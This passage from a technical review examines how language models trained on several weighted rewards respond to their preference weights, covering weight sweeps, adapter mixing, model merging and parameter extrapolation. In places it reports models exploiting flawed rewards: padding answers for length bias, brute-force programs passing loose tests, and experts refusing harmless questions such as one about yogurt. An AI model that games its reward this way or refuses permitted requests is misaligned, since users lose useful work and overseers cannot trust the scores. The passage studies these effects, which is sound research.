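The textbook *Multicriteria Optimization and Decision Making* (2024) warns that weighted sums tend to pick extreme solutions and are risky when the shape of the front is unknown. *Comparing Scalar Objective Functions for Multi-Criteria Engineering Optimization* (2026) sweeps the weights on one concave front and one convex front. The weighted sum switches between endpoints on the concave front and selects unevenly spaced points on the convex one. Equal steps in the weight therefore need not produce equal steps in the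 outcome, even when the front is convex.

Unlike engineering designs, language models can randomize. A model that gives each of two answers half the time has average scores midway between theirs, so mixtures replace any inward curve with a flat stretch. If a model is free to choose any distribution over answers, only flat stretches can therefore cause jumps. At the critical weight for a flat stretch, every mixture of the answers at its two ends is equally good.

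Such weights are rare. Klemenc and Scagliotti (2026) prove in *Trade-off invariance for weighted scalarizations in multi-objective optimization* that with two objectives and positive weights, all optimal solutions at a given weight have the same scores, except at a countable set of weights. But real training stops short of the optimum, so a near-tie can matter as much as a tie. At w = 0.71, the sound answer beats the bloated one by only 0.003, so ordinary training noise could lead the model to either answer.

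*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) analyses the same instability for changes in the reward itself. If several responses tie for best and the policy spreads its probability evenly over them, an arbitrarily small bonus for one of them makes it the only optimum. Moving to that optimum shifts half of the probability if two responses were tied, and 90% if ten were.

Xu also proves that a bonus for randomness, called entropy regularization, makes the change continuous. If a whole response counts as one action, the total probability that shifts between responses is at most the largest change in any response's reward divided by 2β, where β is the strength of the bonus. The same bound holds for a KL penalty, because the reference probabilities stay fixed. In the router example, moving w by 0.1 changes each answer's reward by at most 0.1. At β = 0.2 the bound is 25 percentage points, while the actual shift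 between w = 0.65 and 0.75 is about 10 points. At β = 0.05 the bound is 100 points, which allows any shift.

The evidence that trained language models behave this way is weaker than the mathematical argument. Xu trained versions of a 72-billion-parameter multimodal model with separate reward models for safety, human values and general quality. Slightly modifying the safety reward model changed performance across many safety and values benchmarks, as did removing about 200 ambiguous prompts from the training data. But the experiment did not vary the preference weights. It compared individual trained models, and Xu acknowledges that noise in the optimization also makes runs differ.

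Another of Xu's cases is a reward that gives 1 for a correct maths answer and subtracts 0.0003 for every token by which the answer misses a target length. Models trained on it learned to control the length of their answers without losing accuracy. Xu describes the length term as a tie-breaker between equally correct answers. But an answer that misses the target by 1,000 tokens loses 0.3, nearly a third of the reward for being correct, even though the coefficient is tiny.

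The weighted reward is a poor warning sign of a jump in behaviour, because models with nearly the same weighted reward can write very different text. Kim and colleagues prove that the best achievable weighted reward is a convex function of the weights, and that a small change in the weights can raise it only slightly. In the router example, it rises from 0.700 to 0.725 between w = 0.65 and 0.75, although the best answer changes from sound to bloated. The same property allows a few models to cover many weight settings. On a task with four rewards, they started from a grid of 14,911 weight settings, trained 11 or 12 models, and kept five that scored close to the best across the grid.

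### LambdaMix across eleven settings

LambdaMix has some of the most detailed published sweeps among methods that take preference weights at generation time. For each objective, Karouzos and Aletras train a low-rank adapter, a small set of parameters made up of two matrices whose product has the same shape as the layer it modifies.

During training, the preference weights both mix the adapters and determine which responses the model learns from. For each prompt, the mixed model writes eight responses. Training scores them on both objectives and standardizes each objective's scores within the group, as GRPO does with a single reward. It then takes the weighted sum of the two standardized scores, standardizes the sums across the batch, and updates both adapters with a version of GRPO and a KL penalty of 0.2. Because the standardization depends on the sampled responses, training doesn't maximize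 a fixed weighted sum, and the closed form is only a rough guide to the result.

Training cycles through four weight vectors, all of which start at (0.5, 0.5). Two of them move towards the corners, where one objective has all the weight. By update 40 of 500, the schedule's formula puts more than 99% of the weight in each of these two vectors on one objective, so nearly half of the training takes place at the corners. Settings such as 0.2 or 0.8 get much less training, so the model largely has to interpolate there.

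Karouzos and Aletras tested each model at values of w from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, on three tasks: answering 1,354 prompts helpfully and harmlessly; solving 300 maths problems correctly while obeying instructions about format, length or wording; and rewriting 111 online comments to keep their wording while hiding personal attributes such as age. A reversal is a step at which an objective's average score falls although its weight has risen. The table gives the range of each objective's average score and its number of reversals, in the order the first column lists the objectives. The last column is for a policy that reads the weights from its prompt.

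| Task and objectives | Model | Ranges | Reversals, LambdaMix | Reversals, weights in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: helpfulness, harmlessness | Olmo 3 7B | 3.74, 4.94 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 0.79, 0.32 | 0, 3 | 6, 3 |
| | Qwen3.5-9B | 1.93, 1.98 | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 1.11, 1.68 | 1, 0 | 5, 1 |
| Maths: accuracy, compliance | Olmo 3 7B | 0.573, 0.485 | 0, 0 | 4, 5 |
| | Qwen3-4B | 0.113, 0.107 | 2, 0 | 5, 6 |
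| | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.287, 0.110 | 1, 1 | 1, 5 |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.483, 0.233 | 0, 0 | 4, 5 |
| Rewriting: wording kept, attributes hidden | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.050, 0.072 | 0, 1 | 2, 0 |
| | Qwen3.6-27B | 0.067, 0.135 | 0, 0 | 5, 5 |

LambdaMix's average scores reversed in 10 of 200 steps, and the prompt-based policy's in 77. Scores that fluctuated at random would reverse in about 100, so the prompt-based policy's averages followed its weights only loosely. LambdaMix reversed most often for harmlessness on the safety task with Qwen3-4B, where the range of scores was so narrow that small fluctuations could reverse a step.

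A wide range isn't always an advantage. On the maths task with Qwen3.6-27B, an earlier method that routes among separately trained experts had an accuracy range of 76.7 percentage points, against 48.3 for LambdaMix. The extra range was at the low end, where the model solved fewer problems. LambdaMix's accuracy rose from 47.0% to 95.3% as compliance fell from 97.8% to 74.5%, with every step in the requested direction.

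On the rewriting task, the same model's scores plateaued, with identical results at five of the eleven settings. Karouzos and Aletras suggest that different mixtures selected the same rewrites once nearly all the original wording was kept. Training without standardizing each objective separately removed the plateau but introduced three reversals in how often the rewrites hid the attribute.

They also tested, on Qwen3.5-9B, whether the range comes from mixing the adapters or from weighting the rewards. In one variant, they changed the mixture during training but kept the reward weights equal. In another, they changed the reward weights but kept the mixture equal, and in a third they fixed both. They then tested every variant at the same eleven mixtures.

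| Training on the safety task | Helpfulness range | Harmlessness range |
|---|---|---|
| Both vary (LambdaMix) | 1.931 | 1.982 |
| Only the mixture varies | 0.116 | 0.108 |
| Only the reward weights vary | 0.138 | 0.175 |
| Both fixed | 0.117 | 0.169 |

Varying either part alone gave about the same range as varying neither. The range shrank in the same way on the maths and rewriting tasks. The adapters can produce large changes in behaviour, but only if training rewards different behaviour at different mixtures. Training therefore largely determines how sensitive a model is to its preference weights.

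### The largest step between neighbouring settings

A score's range shows how far it moves in total, but not whether it moves evenly. Dividing the largest change between neighbouring settings by the range would show this. The result is 10% if the score moves in ten equal steps and 100% if it moves in a single jump.

The appendix tables in Karouzos and Aletras list ranges, reversals and the number of distinct results, but not the score at each setting. These figures still put limits on the largest step's share of the range. In a sweep without reversals, the steps add up to the range, so the largest step is at least the average. In each sweep below, the score also changed at a known minimum number of steps, and each of those changes must involve at least one problem or comment.

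| Sweep without reversals | Range | Smallest possible largest step | Largest possible step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths accuracy, Olmo 3 7B | 172 of 300 problems | 18 problems (10%) | 163 problems (95%) |
| Maths accuracy, Qwen3.6-27B | 145 of 300 problems | 15 problems (10%) | 136 problems (94%) |
| Attributes hidden, Qwen3.6-27B | 15 of 111 comments | 3 comments (20%) | 11 comments (73%) |

The minimum is higher in the rewriting sweep because its plateau leaves at most six steps to cover the whole range. The maths figures fit both an almost even sweep and one with a single large jump. Counting reversals doesn't distinguish the two, because a sudden jump in the right direction isn't a reversal.

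For the safety task with Qwen3.5-9B, scores are available for two neighbouring settings, w = 0.4 and w = 0.5. From the first to the second, helpfulness rose from 5.501 to 5.586 and harmlessness fell from 8.622 to 8.487, changes of 4% and 7% of their respective ranges. Both scores therefore changed less than average in the middle of the sweep. Harmlessness had no reversals, so it must have changed more than average at some other step.

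### Smooth averages and abrupt switches

An average can change smoothly with the weight even when individual responses change abruptly. Suppose each of 1,000 prompts switches from a refusal to a full answer at its own critical weight, and these weights are spread evenly from 0 to 1. Each increase of 0.1 then switches 100 responses, and the overall refusal rate falls in a straight line, but a user who tries one prompt at increasing weights sees a single sudden switch.

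The critical weight can differ between prompts even when their scores are the same. In the router example with β at 0.05, the bloated answer becomes more likely than the sound one at w = 0.71 if the two are equally likely under the reference model. If the reference model is 20 times as likely to give the sound answer, the switch happens at w = 0.93. Average behaviour over a set of prompts between these two cases would change much more gradually with w than behaviour on any single prompt.

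The way researchers test models adds to the effect. Karouzos and Aletras used greedy decoding, which always picks the highest-scoring next token, so the response to a prompt stays the same until a change in the weight changes which token scores highest at some position. Each maths answer is also either right or wrong, so the steady rise in average accuracy comes from individual answers switching between wrong and right.

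The average shows only the net result of those flips. A gain of five correct answers could mean that the model solved five new problems and lost none, or that it gained 40 and lost 35. Experiments with extrapolated parameters, which a later section covers, have found such turnover in solved coding problems, along with sweeps in which the results jump discontinuously.

Karouzos and Aletras give one example of a single prompt, a question about manipulation techniques in marketing, answered by the Qwen3.5-9B model:

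| w (helpfulness) | Response | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Declines and offers ethical strategies instead | 4.7 | 10.6 |
| 0.5 | Explains scarcity tactics and warns against fake countdown timers | 5.7 | 5.8 |
| 1 | Explains price anchoring, with an ethical caveat | 8.0 | 7.8 |

Between w = 0 and 0.5, the response changes from a refusal to an explanation and harmlessness falls by 4.8, more than twice the full range of the average over all prompts. Harmlessness then rises by 2.0 as its weight drops to zero, although the average for this model never reversed direction. Three settings aren't enough to determine where the response switches or how narrow the range of weights is over which it does.

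Behaviour can change unevenly as the weights change. Kim and colleagues asked a system that combines next-token scores about killing rabbits for fun. Moving the weights from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.5) left the answer nearly identical, apart from a few stray tokens. A further step of about 0.2, to (0.70, 0.30), produced an answer that differed from those at both corners.

These are single prompts the researchers chose as illustrations, so they can't show how common abrupt switches are. Measuring that would require the score of every prompt at every setting, which sweeps of average scores don't include.

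## Merging models trained on different rewards, from the midpoint to the edge

LambdaMix trains its adapters together, on the kinds of mixtures users will later request. The older approach trains experts separately and then merges them, without training on any mixtures in between.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, introduced the best-known version. They start from one model that can already follow instructions and train a copy of it on each reward. To serve a user, they average the experts' parameters number by number:

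θ = a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ + … + aₙθₙ

Here θ₁ is the full list of the first expert's parameters and a₁ is its merging coefficient. The coefficients are non-negative and sum to 1, and the simplest rule sets each coefficient equal to the corresponding preference weight. In an image-captioning test, this rule did about as well as choosing the coefficients on separate validation data.

Merging is popular because it takes less compute. Two experts, one trained on each reward, can be merged to cover every balance between the rewards, whereas training on the weighted reward takes a new run for each balance. In a comparison by Lee and colleagues, eleven direct runs took about 102 GPU hours and training the two experts took 18.5.

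### Why averaged parameters can still give fluent text

A network's output is not a linear function of its parameters, so the midpoint between two good models could easily be a bad one. Linear mode connectivity rules this out. Frankle and colleagues studied it by training two copies of a network from the same initialization, each with the data in a different random order. *Model Merging* (2026) explains how to measure it with the loss barrier, which is the highest loss on the straight line between two models minus the average loss at its ends. If the barrier is zero, the loss never rises above that average on the line.

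Rame and colleagues' version for several rewards requires a merged model to score at least the weighted average of its experts' scores on every reward. If two experts score 8 and 4 on helpfulness, a merge that weights them equally must score at least 6. They call this a working hypothesis and test it experimentally, since no general proof exists.

The main condition for merging is that the models share a pre-trained starting point. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that models fine-tuned from the same checkpoint stay closer together, which gives tighter guarantees for merging. When the models are close, averaging their parameters is nearly the same as averaging their predictions, and the error shrinks with the square of the distance between them.

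Longer training moves experts further apart, but apparently not far enough to prevent merging. Rame and colleagues doubled the training time on two tasks and still got good results. *Are we Merging the Right Models?* (2026) trained experts until they overfitted. The loss barrier rose with training time but stayed below 0.35 even at five times the reference duration. The paper suggests that low-rank adapters help by restricting how far each expert can move.

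Merging policies by interpolation can fail even when they share a starting point. *LEMUR* (2026) trained pairs of policies for a simulated running robot from the same initialization, with rewards weighted 0.6/0.4 and 0.4/0.6. Although these preferences were close, interpolating between the policies didn't give adequate compromises. Rame and colleagues had more success with a simulated humanoid, but they first pre-trained its policy on a compromise reward.

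A merged model can also be worse than the best of the models it combines, even when those models are connected. *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts* (2026) studied pairs of experts trained on different tasks. The pairs looked connected on data that mixed the two tasks, but choosing the right expert for each input worked better than merging them.

### What the original experiments found

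For their language experiments, Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B with PPO and low-rank adapters. One task was to summarize news stories, with one reward for completeness and another for faithfulness to the source. At every coefficient tested, the merged models scored above the straight line between the two experts' scores, as the hypothesis requires.

The merged models also came close to models trained directly on weighted rewards. Rame and colleagues measured the area between each front and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better. On news summaries, the area was 0.367 for merging and 0.340 for direct training. On summaries of Reddit posts, merging did slightly better, at 1.176 against 1.186.

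The text also stayed fluent. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, moved gradually from one expert's level to the other's, with no spike in the middle. In the published examples, the summaries are grammatical at all eleven coefficients, although several stop mid-sentence at the length limit. Training used outputs of only 16 to 32 tokens, so these experiments could not have revealed much bloat.

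The weak result came from merging three experts for image generation. Merging two experts trained on different aesthetic rewards worked well. Rame and colleagues then added a third, trained to avoid unsafe images. Its reward tended to be higher for low-quality images because the detector flagged them less often. With all three rewards, direct training scored higher than merging.

They suggest that experts trained on antagonistic rewards may end up too far apart to remain connected, and that the rewards may also respond very differently to the same change in parameters. Captioning showed a milder form of this pattern, and merging compared best with direct training when the two rewards were similar. This matters for steerable language models because helpfulness and harmlessness scores often conflict. *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* likewise warns that large differences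 among experts can make a merged policy perform poorly on every objective.

Later results on that pair are mixed. In *Bone Soups*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested Rewarded Soups with Llama 2 7B on helpfulness and harmlessness at eleven weights. They counted how often two settings produced scores in the order their weights called for on both objectives. This held for 84% of the pairs of settings, or about 46 out of 55. On helpfulness and humor, it held for all of them. So merging can give a usable range of models and still put some neighbouring settings in the wrong order.

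### A merge at a corner is the expert itself

With Rewarded Soups, a request for (1, 0) returns the first expert unchanged. Connectivity offers no protection there, because it is a property of the line between the experts and doesn't guarantee that the experts themselves are good. If an expert learned to exploit its reward during training, a request for that reward alone returns a model that exploits it just as much.

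Refusals of harmless questions, such as the one about yogurt, also occurred with Rewarded Soups. Averaging can't have caused the refusals at the corner, because no averaging happens there.

A milder case appears in the news summaries of Rame and colleagues. One story described how mobs in Malawi had killed people suspected of being vampires, leading the United Nations and the US embassy to declare no-go zones. The completeness expert's summary included nearly all of this. The faithfulness expert produced nine words about vigilante violence causing "widespread panic and death", omitting the vampires and the no-go zones. So short a summary makes few claims that a faithfulness scorer could penalize. Mixing in 10% of the completeness expert lengthened the summary to 21 words and added the belief in vampires.

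Merging in a small share of another model does not always remove a bad behavior. Suppose the harmlessness expert begins its answer with a refusal with probability 0.95, and the helpfulness expert does so with probability 0.05. If merging acts like averaging predictions, a merge with 90% of the harmlessness expert refuses with probability 0.86. Under greedy decoding, the merge refuses whenever the harmlessness expert's share is above one half.

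The corner may not give the highest score on its own objective. In the image experiment, Rame and colleagues mixed 10% or 20% of the second aesthetic expert into the first, and the resulting model scored higher on the first expert's reward than the first expert alone.

Another way to soften an expert is to merge it with the model it was trained from. *WARP* (Ramé, Ferret and colleagues, 2024) does this as the last stage of a training method for a single reward. A coefficient of 1 on the trained model gives a high reward and a large KL divergence, and lowering the coefficient reduces both. A provider could answer corner requests with such a blend, but it would weaken the useful behavior the expert had learned along with the reward exploits, much as a stronger KL penalty does.

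### A quadratic example

Xie and colleagues use a model with only two parameters, x and y, to show how merging can miss the optimum even when both experts are perfect. The two rewards are

r₁ = −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)²

r₂ = −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)²

The best model for r₁ is (1, 1) and the best for r₂ is (3, −1). At equal weights, merging gives their midpoint, (2, 0). The true optimum is (2, −0.6), because r₂ is four times as sensitive to y as r₁ is, so the optimal y is closer to r₂'s best value of −1.

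The same calculation works for any weight w on r₁. Setting the derivative of the weighted reward to zero gives x = 3 − 2w, which is exactly what merging gives. For y, the condition is

w(y − 1) + 4(1 − w)(y + 1) = 0

so the optimal y is (5w − 4)/(4 − 3w), whereas the merged y is 2w − 1.

| w | Optimal y | Merged y | Weighted reward lost by merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 | 0 |
| 0.1 | −0.95 | −0.80 | 0.08 |
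| 0.5 | −0.60 | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | 0.38 | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |

Merging is exact at both corners and loses the most reward in between. Near the corners, however, the merged model changes with w at the wrong rate. The optimal y changes at the rate 8/(4 − 3w)², which is 8 at w = 1 and 0.5 at w = 0. The merged y changes at a rate of 2 everywhere, which is a quarter of the optimal rate at w = 1 and four times the optimal rate at w = 0.

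The slow edge is more worrying for a user trying to escape reward hacking. At w = 1, r₂ is −20. Lowering w to 0.9 raises r₂ by 9.1 at the true optimum but by only 3.8 in the merged model. The user of a merged model has to lower w to about 0.69 to bring y down to 0.38, the value direct training would reach at w = 0.9. A small step back from a corner may therefore restore less of the neglected objective than a user would expect from the change in w.

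Choosing a different coefficient reduces the error, but no coefficient removes it. At equal weights, the correct r₁ coefficient is 0.5 for x and 0.2 for y, but merging applies the same coefficient to both. The best compromise is about 0.29, which reduces the lost reward from 0.90 to 0.26.

Rame and colleagues prove a general bound on this remaining loss for quadratic rewards. The bound depends on how much more sharply one reward curves than the other along any parameter. When the two curve identically, the loss is zero. If each expert beats the other by one point on its own reward, the loss at equal weights is at most 0.03 points when the curvatures differ by a factor of 2, and at most 0.17 points when they differ by a factor of 10.

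The quadratic model is only a rough guide to a real language model. It is most plausible when the experts are close together, and it can't represent a sudden switch between two kinds of answer. But it shows that the convention of setting the merging coefficients equal to the preference weights can fail even when the rewards and the training have no flaws.

### Bone Soups: experts trained on mixed rewards

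Xie and colleagues respond by moving the experts inwards, training each expert in Bone Soups on a blend of all the rewards, with one dominant. The mixing level, m, is the dominant reward's share, so experts trained at (0.7, 0.3) and (0.3, 0.7) have m = 0.7.

In the quadratic example, Xie and colleagues use m = 0.6, which gives the two experts (1.8, −0.45) and (2.2, −0.71). Merging them equally gives (2, −0.58), very close to the optimum.

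The merging coefficients now have to account for the blends. Xie and colleagues put the experts' training weights in the columns of a matrix B and look for coefficients a that satisfy Ba = w, where w is the list of preference weights. The solution is a = B⁻¹w, so the rule does invert the reward-mixing matrix. With two objectives and weight w on the first, it simplifies to

a₁ = (w + m − 1)/(2m − 1), a₂ = 1 − a₁

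This is why a (1, 0) request at m = 0.7 gets coefficients of 1.75 and −0.75. The merged model is the first expert plus three quarters of the difference between the first and the second. Xie and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that coefficients can be negative and describe this as a way to reach regions that interpolation can't.

Requests short of the corners can also produce negative coefficients. With two objectives, a coefficient is negative whenever w is above m or below 1 − m. This happens at four of eleven evenly spaced weights when m = 0.8, six when m = 0.7 and eight when m = 0.6. With three objectives and m = 0.6, a corner request gives coefficients of 2, −0.5 and −0.5.

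Applying the rule to the quadratic example shows what the better midpoint costs at the ends. A mixing level of 1 is Rewarded Soups.

| Mixing level | Coefficients for (1, 0) | y at equal weights (optimum −0.6) | y at (1, 0) (optimum 1) | y at (0, 1) (optimum −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 0 | 0.00 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.8 | 1.33, −0.33 | −0.44 | 0.29 | −1.18 |
| 0.7 | 1.75, −0.75 | −0.53 | 0.14 | −1.21 |
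| 0.6 | 3, −2 | −0.58 | 0.06 | −1.23 |

As the mixing level falls, the midpoint improves and both corners get worse. The first corner falls far short of its optimum and the second overshoots. This happens because the optimal y follows a curve as w changes, while merging extends a straight line through two points near the middle of that curve.

Real experts also contain random differences from training, which large coefficients amplify. If the two experts have independent errors of equal size, the typical error of an equal merge is 0.71 times that of one expert. For a corner request, the typical error is 1.4 times that of one expert at m = 0.8, 1.9 times at m = 0.7 and 3.6 times at m = 0.6. A lower mixing level also makes the experts' training rewards more alike, so less of the difference between the experts reflects the objectives.

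### How the fronts behave at their ends

In Xie and colleagues' tests of Bone Soups, the ends of the fronts did better than the quadratic example would predict. The tests used Wu and colleagues' question-answering task, with the same three rewards. The extrapolated ends scored higher than the single-reward experts, even on the reward each expert had trained on.

The single-reward experts were probably not at their optimum, although the quadratic example assumes they were. In training for factuality, KL divergence rose faster in the single-reward run, so it reached the stopping threshold sooner. Runs on mixed rewards were steadier and scored higher on factuality despite giving it less weight. The other rewards may have corrected some of the factuality scorer's mistakes. If so, a mixed expert learns to exploit those mistakes less and passes less of that behavior on to the merged model. But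 subtracting the second expert also removes some of the influence of the reward that restrained the first.

Merging can avoid extrapolation, but doing so seems to give up much of the benefit. Xie and colleagues tested using the preference weights directly as coefficients, so that a corner request returned a mixed expert unchanged. The results were worse than with the matrix rule on all three pairs of objectives, and also worse than Rewarded Soups on factuality and completeness.

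Researchers disagree about how much the mixing level matters. The table below gives each front's hypervolume in the question-answering tests. Hypervolume is the area of scores that a front matches or beats, so larger is better.

| Method | Factuality and relevance | Completeness and relevance | Factuality and completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewarded Soups | 0.28 | 0.82 | 0.17 |
| Bone Soups, m = 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.83 | 0.21 |
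| Bone Soups, m = 0.7 | 0.34 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| Bone Soups, m = 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.86 | 0.20 |

Every mixing level beat Rewarded Soups, and Xie and colleagues conclude that the choice of level has no significant effect. However, the best level differed for each pair. Their selection procedure, which trains for only 20% of the usual steps, chose 0.6 for all three pairs.

Lee and colleagues found a much larger effect with Llama 2 7B on an assistant task. The front collapsed at some mixing levels, most clearly at 0.6, where asking for only one reward requires coefficients of 3 and −2. This may not conflict with the finding of Xie and colleagues, who compared mixing levels on question answering, with the smaller T5-large model, and on Reddit summaries, but not on the assistant task. The front also shows only average scores, so its collapse doesn't establish that the text became incoherent.

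At a mixing level of 0.7, Bone Soups outperformed Rewarded Soups. On BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful requests, Lee and colleagues measured a hypervolume of 9.48 for harmlessness and helpfulness with Bone Soups, against 8.79 with Rewarded Soups. For humor and helpfulness, the figures were 6.98 and 5.54. The researchers left out an optional final step that pushes the merged model further from its starting point, because the released code tuned that step on data overlapping with the training set. The advantage therefore came only from the mixed experts and the matrix rule.

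Six of the eleven preference weights in that comparison required a negative coefficient, so moderate extrapolation doesn't necessarily ruin a merged model. But a single model that Lee and colleagues trained to read its preference weights from the prompt did even better, with hypervolumes of 10.59 and 8.87. The gap was wider at each method's worst weight. On harmlessness and helpfulness, the lowest weighted reward was 0.29 for Rewarded Soups, 0.41 for Bone Soups and 0.76 for the prompt-based model.

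## Extrapolating model parameters beyond the trained models

The coefficients of 3 and −2 that Bone Soups sometimes needs are a case of parameter extrapolation. For two models with parameters θA and θB, the general formula is

θ(a) = (1 − a)·θA + a·θB

At a = 0 this gives the first model, at a = 1 the second, and in between an ordinary merge. Above 1 it goes past θB, and below 0 it goes past θA. If d stands for the difference θB − θA, the same formula reads

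θ(a) = θA + a·d

At a = 2, the new model is as far beyond θB as θB is from θA. No training run has reached that point, and linear mode connectivity doesn't extend to it.

### Why a trend continues for a while and then breaks

Let f be any score that changes smoothly with the parameters, such as average helpfulness or the share of answers that are readable. For a step s = a − 1 beyond θB, a Taylor expansion gives

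f(θB + s·d) = f(θB) + s·g + ½s²·h + higher-order terms

Here g and h are the slope and curvature of f along d at θB. The usual argument for extrapolation relies only on the slope. If f is still rising at θB, a small step further along d should increase it more.

This argument leaves out the second-order term, which grows with the square of the step, while the expected gain grows only in proportion to the step. If h is negative and the higher-order terms are small, the gain peaks at s = −g/h and falls to zero at twice that distance.

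This helps explain why the steered behaviour can keep moving in the intended direction while the text falls apart. The two models differ in that behaviour, so its slope along d is large. Both models are fluent, so fluency has little slope between them and its losses come mainly from curvature. Suppose fluency is best halfway between the models and falls with the square of the distance from there:

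| a | Change in the steered behaviour since a = 0 | Loss of fluency (trained model = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | 3 | 25 |

Long outputs can make the failure look more sudden than this. Suppose that at a = 1 the model has a one-in-a-million chance of starting to degenerate at each token, and that this chance grows as in the last column. Over 30,000 tokens of reasoning, 97% of responses avoid degenerating at a = 1, 89% at a = 1.5 and only 47% at a = 3. Over 500 tokens, about 99% avoid it even at a = 3.

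The coefficient is measured in units of the distance between the two models, so a = 1.5 is a larger step when the models are further apart.

### Small steps past an aligned model

*Weak-to-Strong Extrapolation Expedites Alignment* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses small extrapolation steps to improve models that have already had preference training. Its method, ExPO, extrapolates from the supervised fine-tuned model (θA) past the preference-trained model (θB). Zheng, Wang and colleagues tried values of a from 1.1 to 1.5 and used a separate reward model to pick the best value for each model.

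They justify extrapolation with the first-order argument above. A KL penalty, or its equivalent in DPO, keeps the two models close together, so the expansion has a fair chance of being accurate. The penalty also tends to stop training short of the best point, which leaves room for improvement in the same direction.

ExPO raised the AlpacaEval 2.0 scores of all twelve open models tested, which ranged from 1.8 to 70 billion parameters. In this benchmark, GPT-4 compares each answer with one from a baseline GPT-4 model. The win rate rose by 4.4 percentage points on average, but the judge is biased towards long answers. After correcting for length, the average gain was 2.1 points.

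So about half of the apparent improvement may have been length. A second experiment explains where the extra length could come from. Zheng, Wang and colleagues ran DPO from one starting model on different shares of the same preference data, then extrapolated each result:

| Share of data used | Length-corrected win rate | After extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.1% | 14.7% |
| 10% | 10.4% | 16.3% |
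| 20% | 12.9% | 21.3% |
| 40% | 14.6% | 16.6% |
| 100% | 17.3% | 20.2% |

After extrapolation, the model trained on 20% of the data outperformed the fully trained one. The model trained on 40% gained little, and even a very small extrapolation step made its answers much longer. Higher learning rates and extra passes over the data had a similar effect. In the training data, preferred responses averaged 319 tokens and rejected ones 277, so Zheng, Wang and colleagues suspect that these models had learned length as a shortcut.

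Extrapolation amplifies whatever the difference between the two models contains. If an expert has learned to pad its answers because its reward model scores padded answers higher, extrapolating past that expert should produce more padding. Extrapolation is therefore a poor way to fix an expert that is already hacking its reward.

The choice of models matters even for steps this small. Extrapolating between two instruction-tuned models with different base models easily led to collapse. Extrapolation also brought no gain for two pairs of separately trained models, even though each pair shared a base. Neither model in those pairs was trained from the other, so there was no reason to expect quality to rise steadily along the line between them.

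### From a loose reward to a strict one

Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (*Correctness vs Efficiency*, 2026) extrapolated much further, with a ranging from −2 to 3. They studied models that write programs for competitive programming problems, where automatic tests can check whether a program is correct and whether it is fast enough.

The training used a family of nested rewards. Each reward gives 1 to a program that passes every test whose input is shorter than some limit, and 0 otherwise. The limits range from 100 to a million characters, and the strictest reward uses all the tests. Any program that satisfies a strict reward also satisfies the looser ones. A loose reward is easier to exploit because a slow brute-force program can pass the short tests.

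Zheng, Chambon and colleagues did a separate training run for each reward, starting from the same model and using no KL penalty. They experimented with models of 7 billion and 32 billion parameters, and used the larger one in three settings: reasoning without tools, reasoning with a Python tool, and coding in a terminal. They then ran the full set of tests on the programs each model wrote for problems from the LiveCodeBench benchmark.

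A stricter reward barely changed the share of hard problems that the 32-billion-parameter model solved, and mostly replaced one kind of failure with another. Without tools, and averaged over three random seeds, programs that ran out of time or memory fell from 17.3% of attempts under the 1,000-character limit to 8.7% under the full tests, while wrong answers and crashes rose from 37.5% to 49.0%.

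A slow program can also contain a hidden bug, which would make this comparison less clear. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues therefore gave the slow programs 100 times as long to run. Between 16% and 40% of them passed every test, depending on the setting and the reward. After a further check by another language model, 5% to 32% were reclassified as wrong answers, but the shape of the trade-off stayed the same.

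The next experiment used a model trained with a loose reward as θA and one trained with a strict reward as θB. Merges between the two showed the same trade-off. It continued beyond a = 1, where the extrapolated models wrote fewer slow programs and more wrong ones than the strict model. Below a = 0, it continued in the opposite direction.

For the 32-billion-parameter model with the Python tool, the share of hard problems solved stayed nearly flat from a = −0.5 to a = 1.5. Outside this range, it dropped because format errors rose sharply. Most of these errors occurred because the model used up its token allowance before giving a readable answer. The trade-off between slow and wrong programs was still visible at these settings. As in the table above, the steered behaviour kept changing after the general quality of the output had started to fail.

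The stable range was narrower at 7 billion parameters, where format errors dominated below a = −1. These errors began earlier on hard problems than on medium ones. Among the three settings for the larger model, terminal coding continued the trend most consistently, while reasoning without tools gave more scattered results and degraded sooner.

Another pair of 7-billion-parameter models got worse with even less extrapolation. One was trained to succeed on a single attempt and the other to succeed at least once in eight attempts. At a = −0.5 and a = 1.5, the extrapolated models were already worse, both on single attempts and on the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts. The two models also differed in how far their training had progressed, so d combined several changes. A range of coefficients that is safe for one pair of models may therefore be unsafe for another.

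### Faster programs and different problems solved

At a = 2, the extrapolated model also wrote faster programs than the strict model. Zheng, Chambon and colleagues timed solutions to 141 medium and hard problems that both models solved. The extrapolated model's programs were 1.14 times as fast on average, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.04 to 1.27. On problems where the strict model's program took more than a second, they were 1.30 times as fast.

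A language model judge compared pairs of programs in which the extrapolated version was clearly faster. It attributed 47.9% of the improvements to a better algorithm or data structure, and 32.7% to faster input and output or other constant-factor savings. So moving along d changed more than surface style. But the timing covers only problems that both models solved, and a = 2 lies outside the range where the solve rate was flat, so a user who wants faster programs would have to accept more failures.

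The solve rate is flat across coefficients, but which problems the models solve varies a lot. Of 123 hard problems, the models solved 24.4% at every coefficient, 28.5% at none, and the remaining 47.2% (58 problems) at only some.

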